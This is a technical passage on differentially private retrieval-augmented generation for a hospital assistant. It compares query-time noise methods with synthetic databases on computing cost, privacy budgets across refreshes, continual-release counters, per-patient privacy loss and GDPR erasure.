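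Better tests can find leaks that earlier ones missed. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) examined synthetic emails from a model fine-tuned without DP. Their test was far more sensitive than one test in *The Canary's Echo*, even though both used only the synthetic text. They write that a low audit result is necessary but often not sufficient to call a model private.

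A low average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that AUC may be low even when an attacker can confidently reconstruct a few records. They prefer to measure how many members an attacker can identify with very few false positives. For a hospital, the test should include patients with dozens of records, because a document-level guarantee protects them least.

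## Computing cost and the break-even number of queries

A query-time system does most of its computing while a patient waits for an answer. With a synthetic database, the hospital does this work in one long run before the service opens, and each later answer takes about as much computing as in ordinary RAG. The synthetic database therefore saves computing time only if patients ask enough questions.

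### The cost of one private answer

Ordinary RAG uses one prompt per answer, whereas Grislain's DP-RAG uses one for each document plus one without private documents. For the same documents, the model processes about as much input text with either method. But with 50 documents, DP-RAG computes each answer token 51 times.

| Method | Prompts needed for one answer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, on real or synthetic texts | 1 |
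| DPSparseVoteRAG | 31 to 51 |
| DP-KSA | 81 |
| DP-RAG on Medical Synth | Up to about 160 |

The figure for DP-RAG comes from a variant of its threshold that selects documents accounting for a fixed share of the database's total relevance to the question, instead of a fixed number of documents. Mori and colleagues set this share at 2 per cent for Medical Synth. Because the most relevant documents carry the most weight, the selected documents make up at most about 2 per cent of the 8,000 in the database.

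DPSparseVoteRAG saves no computation on words the model could have written without the documents, because it has to run every prompt to check whether the documents agree.

DP-KSA could use fewer documents, but its answers would be worse. Tang and colleagues varied the number of documents from 10 to 100 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Answer quality barely changed between 10 and 40 documents, rose between 40 and 80, and then levelled off.

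These costs also limit the evidence about accuracy, because Koga et al. and Tang et al. both used only 100 questions per dataset to keep the computing manageable.

### The effect of batching

A GPU can process 50 prompts together in less than 50 times the time it takes to process one. To produce a token, it has to read all the model's weights from memory, but it can use them for many prompts at once. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 GB, and an A100 GPU reads that much in about 10 milliseconds. Extra prompts add little to that time until the GPU's arithmetic or memory becomes the bottleneck.

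On an idle GPU, a private answer may take only a few times as long as an ordinary one. The difference would be larger at a busy hospital, because the batch used for one private answer could have answered dozens of patients.

The published time for a DPSparseVoteRAG answer is 259 seconds, compared with 8 for ordinary RAG. That is about 32 times as long, close to what 31 prompts would take one after another, which suggests that the testers did not batch the prompts.

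DP-KSA is the easiest of the three to spread over several GPUs, because the model writes the 80 preliminary answers independently. In DP-RAG and DPSparseVoteRAG, the model has to process every prompt before any of them can move on to the next token, because they all continue from the same token.

### The cost of generating the database

Mori and colleagues timed DP-SynRAG on the 8,000 documents of Medical Synth, using Llama 3.1 8B on one 40 GB A100 GPU. Clustering took 508 seconds and generation took 1,944, for a total of 2,452 seconds, or about 41 minutes.

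Most of the computation is running the language model. Extracting keywords takes one prompt for each of the N documents, and rephrasing takes at most N × L prompts, where L is the maximum number of clusters per document. With L = 5, that is at most 40,000 rephrasing prompts, and the model generates 70 tokens for each.

Vinod and colleagues timed three other generators, all with the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama on one L40S GPU. The table puts their approximate times beside DP-SynRAG's.

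| Method | Texts produced | Time |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SynRAG (8B model, A100) | Up to 500 of 70 tokens | 41 minutes |
| InvisibleInk, 15 records per text | 1,000 of up to 500 tokens | 4 hours |
| Amin and colleagues' private prediction, 127 records per text | 1,000 of up to 500 tokens | 12 hours |
| Private Evolution, 10 rounds | 1,000 of up to 500 tokens | 18 hours |

The models, GPUs and text lengths differ too much to rank DP-SynRAG against the rest. In the other rows, the number of prompts is only a rough guide to time. The older private prediction method used eight times as many prompts per text as InvisibleInk (128 compared with 16) but took only three times as long.

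DP fine-tuning takes far more compute than DP-SynRAG. Xie and colleagues reported 1,764 GPU-hours for 1.9 million Yelp reviews, which is about 3.3 seconds per record. DP-SynRAG took 0.31 seconds per record with a model about ten times as large, though on different data and possibly different hardware.

Checking the synthetic texts adds little computation. DP-SynRAG's filter needs at most 500 short prompts for Medical Synth, one per text. An assistant that checked ten retrieved texts for every question would reach 500 checks after 50 questions. Mori and colleagues also suggest removing texts with high perplexity or having a model polish them, which would take roughly one more prompt per text.

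Choosing the settings can take more computing than the final run. Vinod and colleagues note that earlier methods needed a search over many combinations of settings, whereas InvisibleInk calculates its clipping limit directly from the privacy budget, the text length and the number of records per text. A hospital that tried ten settings on a public dataset as large as its own would do eleven runs' worth of computing instead of one.

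A synthetic database needs little storage. Even 25,000 texts of 70 tokens each, with a vector of 768 numbers for each text, would take up less than 100 MB.

### The break-even formula

Let G be the computing time needed to generate the database, p the time for a private answer from the source database, and r the time for an ordinary RAG answer. After Q questions, the query-time system has used Qp and the synthetic database has used G + Qr. The two are equal when

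Q = G/(p − r).

With G = 2,452 seconds and an assumed difference of 5 seconds per answer, the break-even is about 490 questions.

DP-SynRAG's running time provides a check on the assumed 5 seconds, because rephrasing a cluster takes nearly the same computation as writing a DP-RAG answer. If generation used all 40,000 prompts, each prompt took about 0.049 seconds of GPU time for 70 tokens. The next table applies this figure to answers of the same length.

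| Documents used for each answer | Extra time per answer | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.5 seconds | about 1,700 questions |
| 50 | 2.4 seconds | about 1,000 questions |
| 80 | 3.9 seconds | about 630 questions |
| 160 | 7.8 seconds | about 320 questions |

An extra 5 seconds corresponds to about 100 documents, which is within the range for DP-RAG but high for DPSparseVoteRAG. The true break-even points may be lower than those in the table because some clusters were probably small, so generation would have used fewer than 40,000 prompts and each prompt would have taken longer.

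Mori and colleagues report that reproducing their main results takes about 48 hours on four A100s. That includes generating about 24,000 DP-RAG answers, so each answer used at most about 29 seconds of GPU time, averaged across three models. At 29 seconds per answer, the break-even would be about 85 questions.

A system that runs its prompts one at a time would break even much sooner. With the published times for DPSparseVoteRAG, the difference is 251 seconds per answer, enough to offset the time for DP-SynRAG's run on Medical Synth after ten questions. But these times come from different set-ups, and batching the prompts would save time with less computation than generating a database.

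### Larger databases and longer answers

Generation time grows roughly in proportion to the number of documents if the number of clusters grows with it. The extra time per answer grows roughly in proportion to the answer's length, because a query-time system repeats the work for every token. The table scales both times on this basis, starting from 5 extra seconds for a 70-token answer.

| Database | Generation time | Break-even, 30-token answers | 70-token answers | 200-token answers |
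|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 documents | 41 minutes | 1,100 | 490 | 170 |
| 400,000 documents | 34 hours | 57,000 | 25,000 | 8,600 |
| 3.2 million passages | 11 days | 460,000 | 200,000 | 69,000 |

The last two rows match the size of University Hospital Essen's collection, counted first in documents and then in passages. The row for whole documents underestimates the computing time, because the clinical documents average eight passages each and take longer to process than the short responses in Medical Synth. Using several GPUs could shorten the 11 days, but the break-even number of queries would not change because the total GPU time would stay the same.

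The hospital could reduce the generation time by keeping the number of clusters at 500. DP-SynRAG keeps only about 80 documents per cluster, so rephrasing would still need about 40,000 prompts. The run for 400,000 documents would then take about 8 hours instead of 34. However, the synthetic database would contain at most 500 texts, far too few for a whole hospital.

The table also assumes that a private answer uses the same number of documents regardless of the database's size. This is true of DPSparseVoteRAG and DP-KSA. But with the DP-RAG setting used for Medical Synth, an answer could use up to 2 per cent of the database, or 8,000 documents for the hospital. Both costs would then grow with the database, and the break-even could stay at a few hundred questions.

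### Counting questions between refreshes

The hospital repeats the generation computation whenever it rebuilds the synthetic database, so the number to compare with the break-even is the number of questions between rebuilds.

Suppose the hospital expects 100,000 questions over two years, each with a 70-token answer. This is four times the break-even number of 25,000 for 400,000 documents, so generating the synthetic database once would use less computing than the query-time system. If the hospital rebuilt the whole database every month, each version would answer only about 4,200 questions, and the synthetic database would use more computing than the query-time system. Regenerating only the affected clusters would reduce the computing needed for each refresh, and so lower its break-even number.

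The timing of the computation matters as well as the total GPU time. A query-time system needs enough GPUs to handle its busiest hour without keeping patients waiting. The hospital can generate a synthetic database overnight on GPUs that would otherwise be idle, so the database may be worthwhile even below the break-even number of queries.

### The privacy break-even comes much earlier

In Mori and colleagues' tests at equal total privacy budgets, DP-RAG soon fell behind DP-SynRAG and failed completely by the twentieth question. At 5 extra seconds per answer, DP-RAG would have used only 100 extra seconds by then, compared with 2,452 for DP-SynRAG.

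Between a handful of questions and about 490, the synthetic database therefore takes more computing than DP-RAG but gives better answers for the same total privacy loss. If the hospital needs one guarantee for all its questions, DP-RAG's answers are no longer useful in this range, so it is no advantage that DP-RAG needs less computing. The computing break-even matters more to a hospital that accepts a separate guarantee for each answer.

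MURAG is an exception because it can keep a fixed total guarantee and still use less computing than DP-SynRAG, however many questions arrive. It does this by withdrawing documents from use. With M = 1, the model reads each document for at most one answer, so the 8,000 documents of Medical Synth could account for at most 8,000 prompts over the system's life. DP-SynRAG needs up to 48,000 for the same documents, including keyword extraction. For each answer, MURAG also runs the model once without documents, but this takes no more computing than an ordinary RAG answer. For texts of similar length, MURAG's computing would approach DP-SynRAG's only at an M of about 6.

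## Keeping the synthetic database current

Hospital records change every day. With query-time noise, the assistant retrieves from the source database, so its next answer can draw on new records and will exclude deleted ones. A synthetic database stays as it was when the hospital generated it. If doctors discover in March that a drug causes a rash, a synthetic database from January will not mention it until the hospital refreshes the database by regenerating all or part of it from the changed records.

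*Only Pay What You Must Spend* favors query-time noise partly because a synthetic database must be refreshed to include new records. This advantage is limited because neither design can report a fact that appears in only one new record. DP-RAG and DP-SynRAG both failed almost completely with fewer than 30 relevant records, so if a new side effect produces ten records a week, patients will wait at least three weeks to learn about it with either design. Refreshing the synthetic database monthly can add another month.

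A query-time system can also miss new records. The system in *Only Pay What You Must Spend* sorts documents into topics and limits how often the assistant may read each topic. If earlier questions have used up the limit for asthma, for example, the system skips every asthma record, including new ones. MURAG avoids this problem because it gives each document its own privacy budget.

The privacy guarantee for the old release still holds after the source database changes. Mori and colleagues write that a refresh is required to maintain the guarantee, but the hospital refreshes to keep the synthetic database accurate, and doing so weakens privacy.

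### What it costs to read records again

Anything computed from the first release is post-processing and adds no privacy loss, but a refresh uses the source database again and does add to it. After a second release, a person's record may have influenced both databases. Anyone who kept a copy of the first can compare the two, so taking the first one offline doesn't undo its privacy loss.

One release at ε = 10 and δ = 0.001 has ρ ≈ 2.20. Twelve monthly releases have a total ρ ≈ 26.4, or ε ≈ 53 at the same δ. To keep the year's total at ε = 10, the hospital would have to limit each release to about ρ = 0.18, or ε ≈ 2.4.

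In DP-SynRAG, one record's influence on a token is proportional to √ρ. Dividing ρ by 12 divides that influence by √12, or about 3.5, so a fact that needed roughly 57 agreeing records now needs about 200.

| Releases per year | Total ε if each has ε = 10 | ε for each if the total is 10 | Records a fact then needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | about 57 |
| 4 | 24 | 4.5 | about 110 |
| 12 | 53 | 2.4 | about 200 |
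| 52 | 171 | 1.1 | about 410 |

Privacy loss accumulates from year to year. If the hospital limits it to ε = 10 in each calendar year, the total loss for a record that stays in the database for five years reaches ε ≈ 28.

The hospital can keep using the earlier releases without using more of its privacy budget, but they don't make up for the smaller budgets because text can't be averaged. If the hospital published noisy counts instead, the average of twelve monthly counts of the same records would be as accurate as one count with the whole budget. A disease with 100 records falls short of the 200 it needs in every monthly release, so each of the twelve releases garbles the disease's name differently.

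### Regenerating everything on a schedule

The simplest policy is to rerun the generator on fixed dates, which should not depend on the records. If a hospital refreshed the database whenever a case of a certain disease arrived, the date alone would reveal the case.

When a database is growing, updating its synthetic version as data accumulate can work better than updating it on a fixed calendar. *Differential Privacy for Growing Databases* (2018) presents a scheduler that does this by rerunning an ordinary DP algorithm. One version keeps accuracy constant however large the database grows and however many queries arrive, and a second becomes more accurate over time.

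The same idea can be tried on DP-SynRAG. Suppose the hospital regenerates its synthetic database each time the source database doubles in size. A fact that keeps its share of the records then has twice as many, so each record needs only half the influence, which takes a quarter of the ρ. The total over all future releases is at most

ρ · (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = (4/3)ρ ≈ 2.9,

or ε ≈ 12, forever.

This schedule suits a new database that is growing fast, but a hospital with 400,000 records that adds 4,000 a month would take more than eight years to reach the first doubling. The schedule also makes new facts harder to capture, because the number of records needed to capture a fact doubles with every release.

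### Generating from new records only

The hospital can instead generate a separate synthetic database from each month's new records and add its texts to the earlier ones. Each record is then in only one batch, so by parallel composition, if each batch has ε = 10, the total is also ε = 10, whether there are 12 batches or 120. *Differentially Private Datastore Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Inference* (Abouelenein and Torki, 2026) also sets out parallel composition.

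The hospital has to form the batches by date. If it closed a batch after every 4,000 records, removing John Smith's record would shift records between all the later batches.

The drawback is that a fact must appear in about 57 records within a single batch to be preserved, which is 1.4 per cent of a month's 4,000. With monthly batches, a condition with 15 new records a month would never appear in the synthetic database, even though it would have 180 records by the end of the year. A quarterly batch would hold 45 of its records, still too few, and a half-yearly batch would hold 90. Longer batches preserve rarer facts, but new facts take longer to reach the database.

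With batches, the language model processes each record only once, so the computing for an update depends on the number of new records, not on the size of the archive. The hospital can also label every text with the date of its batch without weakening the privacy guarantee, because the dates are public. The assistant can then favor the more recent text when two conflict.

### Rerunning only the affected clusters

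Mori and colleagues suggest a partial refresh. DP-SynRAG would extract keywords and compute embeddings only for the new documents, assign them to the existing clusters, and write new texts only for the clusters that received new documents.

This saves computation, though perhaps less than expected. If each of 4,000 new records joins five of 25,000 clusters at random, about 55 per cent of the clusters receive at least one new record. Real records concentrate on common subjects, so the true share would probably be lower.

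Mori and colleagues do not analyse the privacy of a partial refresh, but it can be estimated from the parts of their theorem. At the published settings, generating text from one cluster has a privacy loss of ρ ≈ 0.42. When a new record triggers a rerun, the old records in that cluster incur this loss again. A record whose five clusters all rerun incurs 2.10, compared with 2.20 for a full regeneration. Common clusters would receive new records every month, so a guarantee for the year has to allow for a record whose five clusters all rerun monthly. The total for twelve months is then ε ≈ 52, compared with 53 for full monthly regeneration.

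Choosing which clusters to update causes a more serious problem. Suppose John Smith's record is the only new one with the keyword "leprosy". With his record, the system rewrites the leprosy text, and fresh random draws almost certainly change the wording. Without it, the system keeps the old text. No finite ε allows a result to be nearly certain with one person's record and impossible without it. The composition lemma in Mori and colleagues' proof doesn't apply, because it assumes that the system runs on every cluster.

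There are at least three ways to repair this:

- The hospital can rerun the clusters in a fixed rotation, one twelfth of them each month. Every record then incurs the cost of its clusters once more during the year, for a total of ε ≈ 15.
- It can count the new records in each cluster, add noise, and rerun the clusters whose noisy counts are high. One record changes at most five counts, so with ρ = 0.1 the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A cut-off of 20 would cause about one false alarm among 25,000 clusters. The hospital would still need to limit how often it reruns any one cluster.
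- It can use the old keywords but write the additional texts from new records only. This avoids a second reading of the old records, and it needs enough new records in each cluster, as batches do. The system must still run on every cluster, or choose among them by noisy counts.

### Subjects that did not exist before

A partial refresh also keeps the old list of keywords. When a new virus appears, its first records contain words such as "fever" and "cough", so they join clusters full of older influenza records. The texts from those clusters will still describe influenza.

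The hospital can find new keywords by running the noisy histogram on the new records alone. This adds a privacy loss of ρ = 0.1 for those records and none for the rest. It should then apply the new keywords only to new records. DP-SynRAG assigns each document to its rarest keywords first and stops at five, so applying a new rare keyword to an old record could push that record out of one of its current clusters. Even clusters without new records would then change, and the hospital would have to regenerate those too.

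The vocabulary has to be public, so the hospital should take the names of new viruses and drugs from public announcements, not from its own patients' files.

### A counter that never starts again

For simple counts, "continual release" methods work better than either rereading all the data or treating each month separately. They publish an updated result at every step, with one privacy guarantee for the whole series.

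The basic tool is the binary-tree counter, which Perrier, Asghar and Kaafar (2018) illustrate with eight steps in *Private Continual Release of Real-Valued Data Streams*. Suppose the hospital wants to publish a running total of asthma diagnoses at the end of each month for eight months. It computes a noisy count for each month, for the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, for the halves 1–4 and 5–8, and for the whole period 1–8. Each running total is then the sum of at most three of these counts.

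| End of month | Noisy counts added together |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 1–2, 3 |
| 4 | 1–4 |
| 5 | 1–4, 5 |
| 6 | 1–4, 5–6 |
| 7 | 1–4, 5–6, 7 |
| 8 | 1–8 |

A diagnosis from month 3 is included in only four counts: month 3, months 3–4, months 1–4 and months 1–8. If the hospital instead published a running total with fresh noise every month, a diagnosis from month 1 would be included in all eight totals. In general, a tree over N steps includes each step in log₂N + 1 sums, as *CityOS* (2026) sets out for a system of urban sensors.

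Eight steps are too few to make the tree worthwhile. With a total ρ of 0.1, the noise in the tree's month-7 total has a standard deviation of 7.7, compared with 6.3 for fresh totals. With daily updates over 1,024 days, the tree's largest standard deviation is about 23, compared with 72 for fresh totals.

Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026) prove in *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* that no method can make this error grow more slowly. For a stream of n steps and a fixed privacy budget, the largest error over the whole stream grows as (log n)^1.5, or as (log n)² when δ = 0. This holds even for a method that receives the whole stream in advance, so the difficulty comes from having to publish every running total. The growth is slow; at the first rate, extending daily updates from ten years to a hundred would increase the largest error by about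 45 per cent.

### Synthetic data from a stream

Several methods use such counters to keep a synthetic database up to date. He, Vershynin and Zhu (2024), in *Online Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation*, treat each record as a point in a cube with d dimensions. Their algorithm does the following:

1. It divides the cube into halves, quarters and so on, and makes the regions smaller as more points arrive.
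2. It runs a private counter in each region.
3. It adjusts the noisy counts so that none is negative and the parts add up to the whole.
4. It places that number of synthetic points in each region, at positions that do not depend on the real ones.

After t real points have arrived, the algorithm has published t synthetic ones, and a single ε covers the entire series even if it never ends. The error is the average distance the synthetic points would have to move to match the real ones. At a fixed ε, it is at most about log(t) · t^(−1/d).

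For locations on a map, d is 2, and 400,000 points give an error of about 0.02 of the map's width, ignoring constants. For text embeddings with 768 dimensions, t^(−1/d) is 0.98, so the bound exceeds the cube's width and guarantees nothing.

*An Algorithm for Streaming Differentially Private Data* (Kumar, Strohmer and Vershynin, 2024) presents a method that also handles deletions. At each step, the method takes the difference between today's data and yesterday's, adds noise, and uses the result to update the previous synthetic data. A patient's admission to hospital is one change and the discharge is another. Kumar and colleagues designed the method for maps, such as the locations of people with an active coronavirus infection.

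Dividing space into regions works badly for wide tables, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of columns. *Differentially Private Synthetic High-dimensional Tabular Stream* (Kumar, Strohmer and Vershynin, 2024) therefore fixes a list of counting queries in advance, such as the number of patients over 50 who have had asthma and tested positive for COVID-19. The algorithm tracks each query it selects with a counter and reuses information from its earlier synthetic data. In the paper's experiments, this was more accurate than running a separate generator on each step's changes, which is the tabular equivalent of monthly batches.

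*Private Synthetic Data Generation in Bounded Memory* (Holland, Camtepe and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that reads a stream once, keeps only a small summary, and releases its result at the end. The paper notes that continual-release counters could replace the generator's ordinary ones to provide a new result after every update.

### Why the counters do not carry over to text

There seems to be no comparable method for free text. The closest work is theoretical. In *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*, Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026) define a language as a set of strings. An adversary chooses one language from a known list and reveals its strings one by one. The generator must eventually produce only new strings from that language. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that a generator can do this for any countable list, with a single ε for its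 entire output. With k possible languages, it may need on the order of k/ε more examples than a non-private generator.

The result concerns only whether a string is valid, so a text can be a well-formed patient record and still name the wrong drug. Benchmarks don't fill this gap either. Liu and colleagues plan to release a new version of ContinuousBench every quarter, but each version tests a generator on one fixed collection.

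A counter saves privacy budget by storing noisy sums and reusing them. This would work for DP-SynRAG's keyword histogram, which consists of counts, and for Abouelenein and Torki's datastore, which holds noisy votes for classifying texts into up to 14 categories. But a text generator cannot reuse its sums, because the scores for the next token depend on all the words before it, and those words differ from one text to another.

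The tree's intervals might still be useful if the hospital generated a synthetic database for each one as it ended. In month 7, the assistant would retrieve from the databases for months 1–4, 5–6 and 7. The generator would read each record four times over eight months. At a total of ε = 10, each reading would get a quarter of the ρ, so a fact would need about 114 records in an interval to appear in that interval's database. The condition with 15 new records a month would have 120 after eight months and would appear then. A fact with 80 records, all from the same month, would never appear, although a monthly batch would have preserved it at once. These results are calculated, and nobody seems to have tested the method.

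### A synthetic base with access to recent records

A hospital could also use both designs. The synthetic database would cover everything up to the last quarter, and MURAG would answer from the real records that have arrived since. Each record belongs to only one part at a time, so if each part has a budget of 10, the total is also 10 while this division lasts.

At M = 1 and 50 records per answer, a quarter's 12,000 new records would run out after at most 240 answers. A hospital that expects 100,000 questions over two years receives about 12,500 a quarter, so MURAG could answer roughly 2 per cent of them. This might be enough if the assistant used the real records only for questions about new subjects, such as a drug approved that spring. It should identify these questions from their wording or from gaps in the synthetic database, because checking how well the real records match would itself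 need privacy protection.

When the quarter ends, the hospital has to read the recent records again to include them in the next synthetic batch, and the privacy budgets for the two uses add up. A record that has already used ε = 10 on answers would reach 20. Splitting a budget of 10 evenly between answers and the synthetic batch would leave too little for useful answers, because DPSparseVoteRAG mostly needs ε = 10 to beat a model without retrieval. DP-KSA needs only about ε = 2, but its δ is above zero, and according to Zhang, the guarantee for MURAG's per-document budgets requires answers with δ = 0.

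The hospital can update the synthetic database without reading those records again by adding MURAG's stored answers to it. This causes no further privacy loss, but the answers would cover only what patients asked about.

### Patients who return every month

All these totals are for protecting a single document, but someone with a chronic illness may add a new one every month. Kumar and colleagues object that many companies simply rerun a DP algorithm on all the data so far, as if people's future data were unrelated to their past data.

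The next table gives the bound for a patient who adds one record a month for a year, when each release has a document-level ε of 10 at δ = 0.001. It uses the rule that the privacy loss for m records in the same release is at most m²ρ.

| Policy | Total ρ for the patient | ε for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly batches of new records | 12 × 2.20 | 53 |
| One release at the end of the year | 144 × 2.20 | 411 |
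| Full regeneration every month | 650 × 2.20 | 1,630 |

For a person who adds one record a month for a year, monthly batches give the smallest privacy loss. Each batch contains only one of her records, so the losses add up without being squared. In a single release, all twelve records could push the same words in the same direction. Full regeneration each month uses one of her records in January, two in February and so on up to twelve in December, and the squares of these numbers add up to 650.

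Even 53 is far too high. The hospital could allow each patient only one record per year, but then the assistant would learn nothing from how an illness develops. The hospital could also merge each patient's records into one file, but the file would change after every visit, and each new version would have to be read again.

### Corrections

A correction is a deletion followed by an insertion. If a doctor changes John Smith's diagnosis from asthma to heart failure, Kumar and colleagues' method would count two changes and double the ε. With monthly batches, the hospital could add the corrected record to the current batch. His record would then be in two releases, for a total of ε ≈ 15, and the old diagnosis would still slightly influence the earlier texts.

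A hospital that corrects a single diagnosis in its records can wait until the next scheduled release to update the synthetic database. Differential privacy ensures that one diagnosis has little effect on the synthetic text, so correcting it would also have little effect.

With MURAG, a corrected document should inherit what remains of the old version's privacy budget. If each version started with a full budget, a document corrected five times could use six full budgets. The same applies to a document that someone deletes and later uploads again.

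Errors that affect many records matter much more, and the hospital can often fix them without reading the source database. When a regulator withdraws a drug, staff can delete every synthetic text that recommends it. The decision uses only the public announcement and the synthetic texts, so it is post-processing. Similarly, if a laboratory machine gave wrong readings from March to May and the hospital had labelled its batches by date, staff could remove the texts about that test from those months using the machine's maintenance log instead of patients' files.

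### Deletion and the right to erasure

When a patient asks the hospital to delete her record, a query-time system can stop using it at once, but its earlier answers remain in other people's conversations, and any stored copies also remain. In a synthetic database, her record may have influenced several texts, and no one can remove its contribution from them.

Differential privacy is a partial substitute for deleting a patient's data from the synthetic database. If the patient had never been in the hospital's records, the probability of producing exactly the same synthetic database would differ by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from the allowance δ. At ε = 1, the hospital can reasonably argue that the database is almost what it would have been without her. At ε = 10, the bound alone provides little support for that claim. The argument is weakest for patients with dozens of records.

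As *Only Pay What You Must Spend* notes, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people request deletion at any time. However, Article 17 requires erasure only on certain grounds, such as when a patient withdraws consent and the hospital has no other legal basis for using the data. It also makes exceptions, for instance when another law requires the hospital to keep the record, as is common for medical files.

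The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. A synthetic text is anonymous if no one could identify a person from it by means they are reasonably likely to use. The regulation doesn't mention differential privacy or set a maximum ε. A hospital would probably need evidence from audits as well as a privacy proof, especially at ε = 10.

Regenerating the database after every deletion request would be a poor way to comply. With 100 patients a year requesting deletion, full regenerations at ε = 10 would bring everyone else's total ε to about 298. Rerunning only the clusters that contained the deleted record would expose the person who asked for deletion, since anyone with the old version could see which subjects had changed. It is safer to remove the record from the source database immediately and leave it out of the next scheduled release.

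The refresh method also determines how much data the hospital has to keep. To rerun old clusters, it needs the original documents, their embeddings and their cluster assignments, and it must find and delete a patient's data in all three. With batches, the system no longer needs the documents once the generator has written the synthetic texts, so the hospital can remove them from the system even if it has to keep the patient's official chart.

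Copies of the synthetic database are harder to deal with, because other hospitals may have downloaded it and developers may have trained models on it. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend recording where synthetic data go, partly so that organisations can show they comply with the rules. With such a record, the hospital can tell known recipients to replace an old version. It cannot recall a database it has published openly, so before the first release it has to choose an ε that it could accept permanently.
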